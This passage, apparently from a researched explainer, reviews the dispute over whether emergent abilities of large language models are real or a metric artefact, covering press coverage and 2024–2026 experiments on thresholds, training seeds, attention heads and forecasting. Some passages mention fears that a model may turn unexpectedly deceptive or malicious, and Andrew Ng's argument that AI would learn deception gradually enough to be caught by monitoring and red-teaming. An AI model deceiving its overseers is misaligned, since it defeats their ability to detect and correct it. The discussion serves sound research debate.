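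Other critics had attributed the apparent jumps to the logarithmic axis that the graphs usually use for model size. Wei redrew the arithmetic graph with a linear axis and still found a spike between about 7 and 13 billion parameters. Wei conceded that the curve might look smooth with enough models of intermediate size, but argued that the rise would still be unpredictable from the flat part. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but Wei wrote that some behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

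### The disclaimer and the headlines

In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but shortly afterward warned readers not to conclude that language models are incapable of such abilities. In the final version they kept the title, but softened the claim about metrics to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and moved the warning to the start of a new section on limitations.

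Much of the coverage appeared before that revision and left out the disclaimer. Vice's *Scary ‘Emergent’ AI Abilities Are Just a ‘Mirage’ Produced by Researchers*, published within days of the first preprint, described an emergent ability as one that a model "ostensibly was not designed to possess" and contrasted the paper with the Bengali claim from *60 Minutes*. But the paper doesn't address Bengali or the contents of a model's training data, and a skill that nobody designed can still improve smoothly with model size.

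The researchers encouraged the broad reading. In a joint email to Vice, they described the fear that one model might be trustworthy and the next unexpectedly deceptive or malicious, then wrote that "there's no giant leap of capability". Their experiments covered arithmetic, BIG-bench tasks and image networks, but did not measure deception or malice. They were more careful elsewhere in the email, in a comparison with baseball. If scouts record players' average hitting distance, the scores will vary smoothly, but if they record only whether each player's average exceeds 325 feet, most players will score 0 and a few will score 1. The researchers called both metrics valid.

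Stanford HAI published *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* on 8 May 2023, eight months after it published Wei and Bommasani's article on emergence. The later article omitted the disclaimer and gave the number of metrics as 29 instead of 39. It told readers not to worry about "accidentally stumbling onto" artificial general intelligence, and quoted Schaeffer as saying that "we should be able to see it coming". That reassurance goes well beyond the evidence, because seeing it coming would require knowing in advance which smooth quantity to watch and what level of it was dangerous.

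The Decoder's article *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged* reported the disclaimer and suggested that few-shot learning, which the team had not examined, might be a real emergent ability.

In February 2024, Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gave more space to objections to the critique. Sanmi Koyejo, the paper's senior author, told the magazine that strong claims of emergence depend as much on measurement as on what the models are doing, a milder position than "mirage". Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when, so the abilities "are still unpredictable". Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps remain even with continuous metrics or single-step answers.

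Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, used the paper in 2024 to argue against fears of an AI-caused catastrophe. In the letter *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, he described how his five-year-old daughter had recruited her three-year-old brother to mislead him at hide-and-seek, in a whisper he could easily hear. Ng expected AI to learn deception just as gradually, leaving people plenty of time to notice.

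Ng compared exact match to a combination lock with ten digits, where the chance of getting all ten right seems to jump although the chance for each digit rises slowly. With chances of 50%, 90% and 99% per digit, the lock opens 0.1%, 35% and 90% of the time. But if a harmful act needs ten correct steps, the danger rises in the same way, and people get an early warning only if they have been measuring the separate steps. Ng did make his confidence conditional on continued monitoring and on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

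A simplified version of the paper's claim was still circulating in 2026. ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of slides from Stanford, summarises the paper as answering "no" to the question of whether emergence is real. A later slide casts doubt on whether the capabilities people care about are smooth functions of token probabilities. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the original disclaimer, reporting only that emergent abilities "might be a mirage".

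## What experiments from 2024 to 2026 found

The 2023 dispute left three questions that experiments could answer: whether jumps in performance remain under continuous metrics, whether smaller models show any early signs of them, and whether the thresholds in Wei and Tay's post hold for newer models. Retraining PaLM-sized models many times would have cost too much, so researchers mostly trained many small models or examined the same model at many points in its training.

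### Jumps under continuous metrics

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (March 2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University compared models by pre-training loss, the average prediction error on ordinary text, instead of by size. They tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on twelve tasks throughout training, according to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey* (2026). On four tasks, including MMLU and GSM8K, accuracy stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then climbed. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam test, this pattern remained when they used the Brier score and a second continuous metric.

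Models with the same loss also did equally well regardless of size, provided they had the same training data, tokenizer and architecture. But it is no clearer why an ability should appear abruptly at a certain loss than at a certain size.

One possible reason is chance. Most scaling studies plot a single training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch with 200 random seeds per size. A random seed is the number that fixes a run's random starting values and often the order of its data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards with hints that marked each digit's position. The researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

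Every run failed at the smallest model sizes. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a cluster of successes and a cluster of failures. As the models grew, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

A made-up example shows how this affects a typical graph. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 0%, and the chance of success rises by 20 percentage points with each step up in model size.

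| Model size | Chance of success | Average of many runs | One team's single runs | Another team's single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 90% | 0% |
| 4 | 70% | 63% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% |

Both teams would report an emergent ability, but at different thresholds. With these odds, 57% of teams that train one model per size would see a single clean jump, and nearly all the rest would get a curve that goes up and down.

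Successful runs, however, appeared suddenly when the models went from two layers to three, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a graph of single runs would overstate the minimum. On a second task, counting, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the models got wider because the chance of success dipped, although the successful runs kept improving. A similar dip might explain why accuracy falls before rising sharply on some of the tasks Wei had pointed to, but the evidence comes only from a toy problem.

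To check whether exact-match scoring had created the two clusters, the team scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token. The clusters remained under this measure, which is continuous and does not multiply probabilities together, so it cannot produce a jump the way pᴸ does.

Zhao and colleagues then tested a real language model, Qwen2.5, on a real benchmark, MMLU. They replaced the model's last attention layer and output layer with random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the 0.5-billion-parameter version. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near 0%. When it made up 10%, the runs split into one cluster near 0% and another at or above 25%, the score expected from random guessing. When it made up more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter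 version consistently reached that score when MMLU made up 10% of the mixture.

The two clusters in the 10% mixture also appeared in the loss on MMLU, and a statistical test made a single cluster very unlikely (p < 0.001). The loss on the training text had one smooth peak. This is good evidence against a pure metric effect, but a score near 0% on a four-option test means the model was not giving valid answers. The jump came largely from learning the answer format, which is a much smaller achievement than learning law or history. The 80 runs also shared everything Qwen2.5 had learned below its last layer, so they vary less than 80 independently trained models would.

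### What changes inside a model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues at New York University studied when a skill appears during training. They used Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints, or saved copies, from throughout training. At each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, they examined ten training runs with different random seeds and 154 checkpoints per run.

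In the main task, a model had to continue a sequence of numbers that it had already seen once in its input. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, and larger ones learned it earlier on average. In the run the team plotted, the probability of the correct number stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints.

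Probability is a continuous metric, but on a graph that runs from 0 to 1 it can hide early progress that the loss would show. The stronger evidence comes from the models' attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. Baherwani and colleagues recorded the heads' attention patterns at the first checkpoint that had the skill and copied them into the checkpoint just before it, leaving everything else unchanged. Copying the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. One head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token that needed copying, and the task required both.

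The same method worked on three other tasks. It made each skill appear at most 1,000 steps earlier in a training run of 143,000 steps, and the team had chosen the heads by how much they helped. Still, the method is an intervention, whereas most earlier evidence consisted of curves.

Results on a synthetic task suggest why such learning is abrupt. Each output bit depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits, out of sixteen, was odd or even. Knowing only two of the three doesn't help predict the output, so a model that has found part of the pattern does no better than one that has found none. The loss fell in steps as the model learned one output after another. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the correct positions, the model learned smoothly and almost immediately.

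These jumps happen during training, while the post described jumps between finished models. One can produce the other if every model trains for the same number of steps. A model size that typically needs slightly more steps to learn a skill will lack it, and a somewhat larger size will have it, even though learning time changes gradually with size. But the Pythia models tested all had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the skills were elementary. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to larger models and harder abilities.

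### Gradual curves and the verdict of the reviews

Jumps tend to disappear when researchers pool many models. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang of two public leaderboards, one with 1,186 models and one with 4,569. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size, although some curves rose and fell. We would expect the same result if different models jumped at different sizes, as in the third column of the table above, so it does not show that any one family improved gradually.

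Randomness may also matter less in ordinary training than in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, cites a comparison of training runs by van der Wal and colleagues (2025). Abilities generally appeared at similar stages in different runs, but a few runs differed substantially.

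Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations. They consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

Berti and colleagues criticize the mirage paper more strongly. That paper's survey of BIG-bench counted a result as possibly emergent only if its measure of sudden change was above 100. For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the measure is 8.5, which is the total change of 85 points divided by a typical step of 10. Most people would call that a jump, so the small number of emergent metrics in the survey depends heavily on a strict cutoff.

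The survey also adopts the standard in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that an ability is most convincingly emergent when researchers can identify a simple internal mechanism that explains it. The attention patterns in Pythia are a step toward such an explanation. Researchers have not yet tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list against this standard.

### Predicting jumps from smaller models

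A jump that survives a change of metric could still be predictable, as Wei had challenged the critics to show.

The 2024 follow-up by Schaeffer and colleagues shows why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from training compute. Across five model families and twelve benchmarks, they measured how closely each score tracked compute on each question. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they considered only the listed options and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, that share fell to 40%. Converting the result to accuracy weakened the relationship further.

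Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on how a model distributes probability among the wrong options. For example, a model might give the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong option, but incorrectly if one wrong option gets 0.5. A forecaster who knows only the 0.4 can't tell which will happen, and averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem.

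Switching to the Brier score did little to restore the link with compute, although three of the researchers had used that score a year earlier to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. A metric can therefore make a curve smooth without making it predictable, which supports Wei's argument.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the effect of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. They found that a fine-tuned model starts to score above chance at a higher pre-training loss than a model given only a few solved examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning therefore makes the jump in performance appear in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data makes it appear in even weaker ones.

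They used this to make forecasts in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model, on different amounts of task data. These checkpoints had 3 billion parameters and scored at or very near chance without fine-tuning.
2. They fitted a curve for the loss E at which performance starts to rise, E = k(log D)ᵃ + C, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, a and C are constants.
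3. They reduced D to the handful of examples in a normal prompt and read off the predicted E.

Snell and colleagues then tested the method on versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four benchmarks. On MMLU and GSM8K, the method worked using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to emerge, but on a common-sense test and a grammar test it needed models trained with about half. As they point out, OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's performance from much further ahead, but for abilities that had already begun to improve in the smaller models.

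The method partly answers Wei's challenge by predicting when performance will start to improve, though not how high it will rise. The larger models already existed, so the team was testing its predictions against known results. In its one real forecast, the team predicted that LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a set of difficult programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but it could not check this because the largest version has 70 billion. The method also needs training examples of an ability, so it cannot be used to predict one that nobody has thought to test for.

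By 2026, forecasts had improved for tasks on which models were already being measured. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a neural network on the learning curves of open models. Given the first 20% of a new training run, it predicted accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of the run with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. Conventional S-shaped curves had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers supplied them with the true future loss.

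A low average error does not mean that the network can predict jumps, because flat curves are easy to predict. On MMLU, guessing the average accuracy of the training models was off by only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues found in *Small-Scale Experiments* (October 2026) that poor tuning is one reason small models have predicted the performance of large ones badly. They could see no scaling law for the loss when they tried 4 combinations of training settings per model size, but with 256 they got an accurate one from models as small as 4 million parameters. Individual abilities are harder to predict. The paper cites an earlier result that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and says that better metrics reduce the irregularity in scaling but don't eliminate it.

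Signals from inside a model might give earlier warning of new abilities. Barez and colleagues report cases in which an internal mechanism formed before the matching ability appeared in tests. In nearly all of these studies, however, researchers worked backwards from a finished model whose abilities they already knew.

### Whether the thresholds of 2022 lasted

The parameter thresholds did not hold for later models. In the emergence paper, no model with fewer than 70 billion parameters clearly beat chance on MMLU. Snell and colleagues found that OpenLLaMA, with 7 billion, did so by the end of its training. Sun and Wang found that gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the older of the two leaderboards they studied, which has six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.

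The first OpenLLaMA checkpoint to beat chance on MMLU had used about 5 × 10²² FLOPs, well below the 3 to 5 × 10²³ used by the first successful models in 2022. This doesn't show that the compute threshold moved, because the post's graph had few models around that lower amount of compute.

Thresholds in model size and in training compute can differ because small models now train on far more text. OLMo, an open model in Schaeffer and colleagues' study, has a 7-billion-parameter version trained on up to 2.4 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, that took about 10²³ FLOPs. LaMDA with 68 billion parameters is almost ten times as large but took nearly the same compute, 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) note that developers commonly train small models well past the point that makes best use of training compute, because small models are cheaper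 to run. If ability follows loss, as Du and colleagues found, these models can reach the same thresholds as much larger ones. PaLM's largest version still used about 25 times as much compute as OLMo, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

Better data also moves the threshold. The two versions of OpenLLaMA differ only in their training text. When Snell and colleagues compared them by their loss on the same reference text, the second version began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss. The loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found are therefore specific to a training set. The mixture of training data can matter more than the total. In a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, described in Berti and colleagues' survey, models learned almost nothing from a set of biographies when it made up too small a share of the training data, even if each fact appeared thousands of times.

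The threshold also depends on the prompt. According to the same survey, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3 and three other model families on 22 tasks without solved examples, and almost all the supposed emergent abilities disappeared. The two exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that most of these abilities come from in-context learning, the general skill of picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt. On this view, much of what looked like untaught skills was this one skill applied to many tests.

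Berti and colleagues doubt that this still holds, since newer models such as OpenAI's o3 do very well on mathematics and science. But OpenAI trained o3 specifically to reason, so its scores do little to explain why GPT-3 needed examples in 2022.
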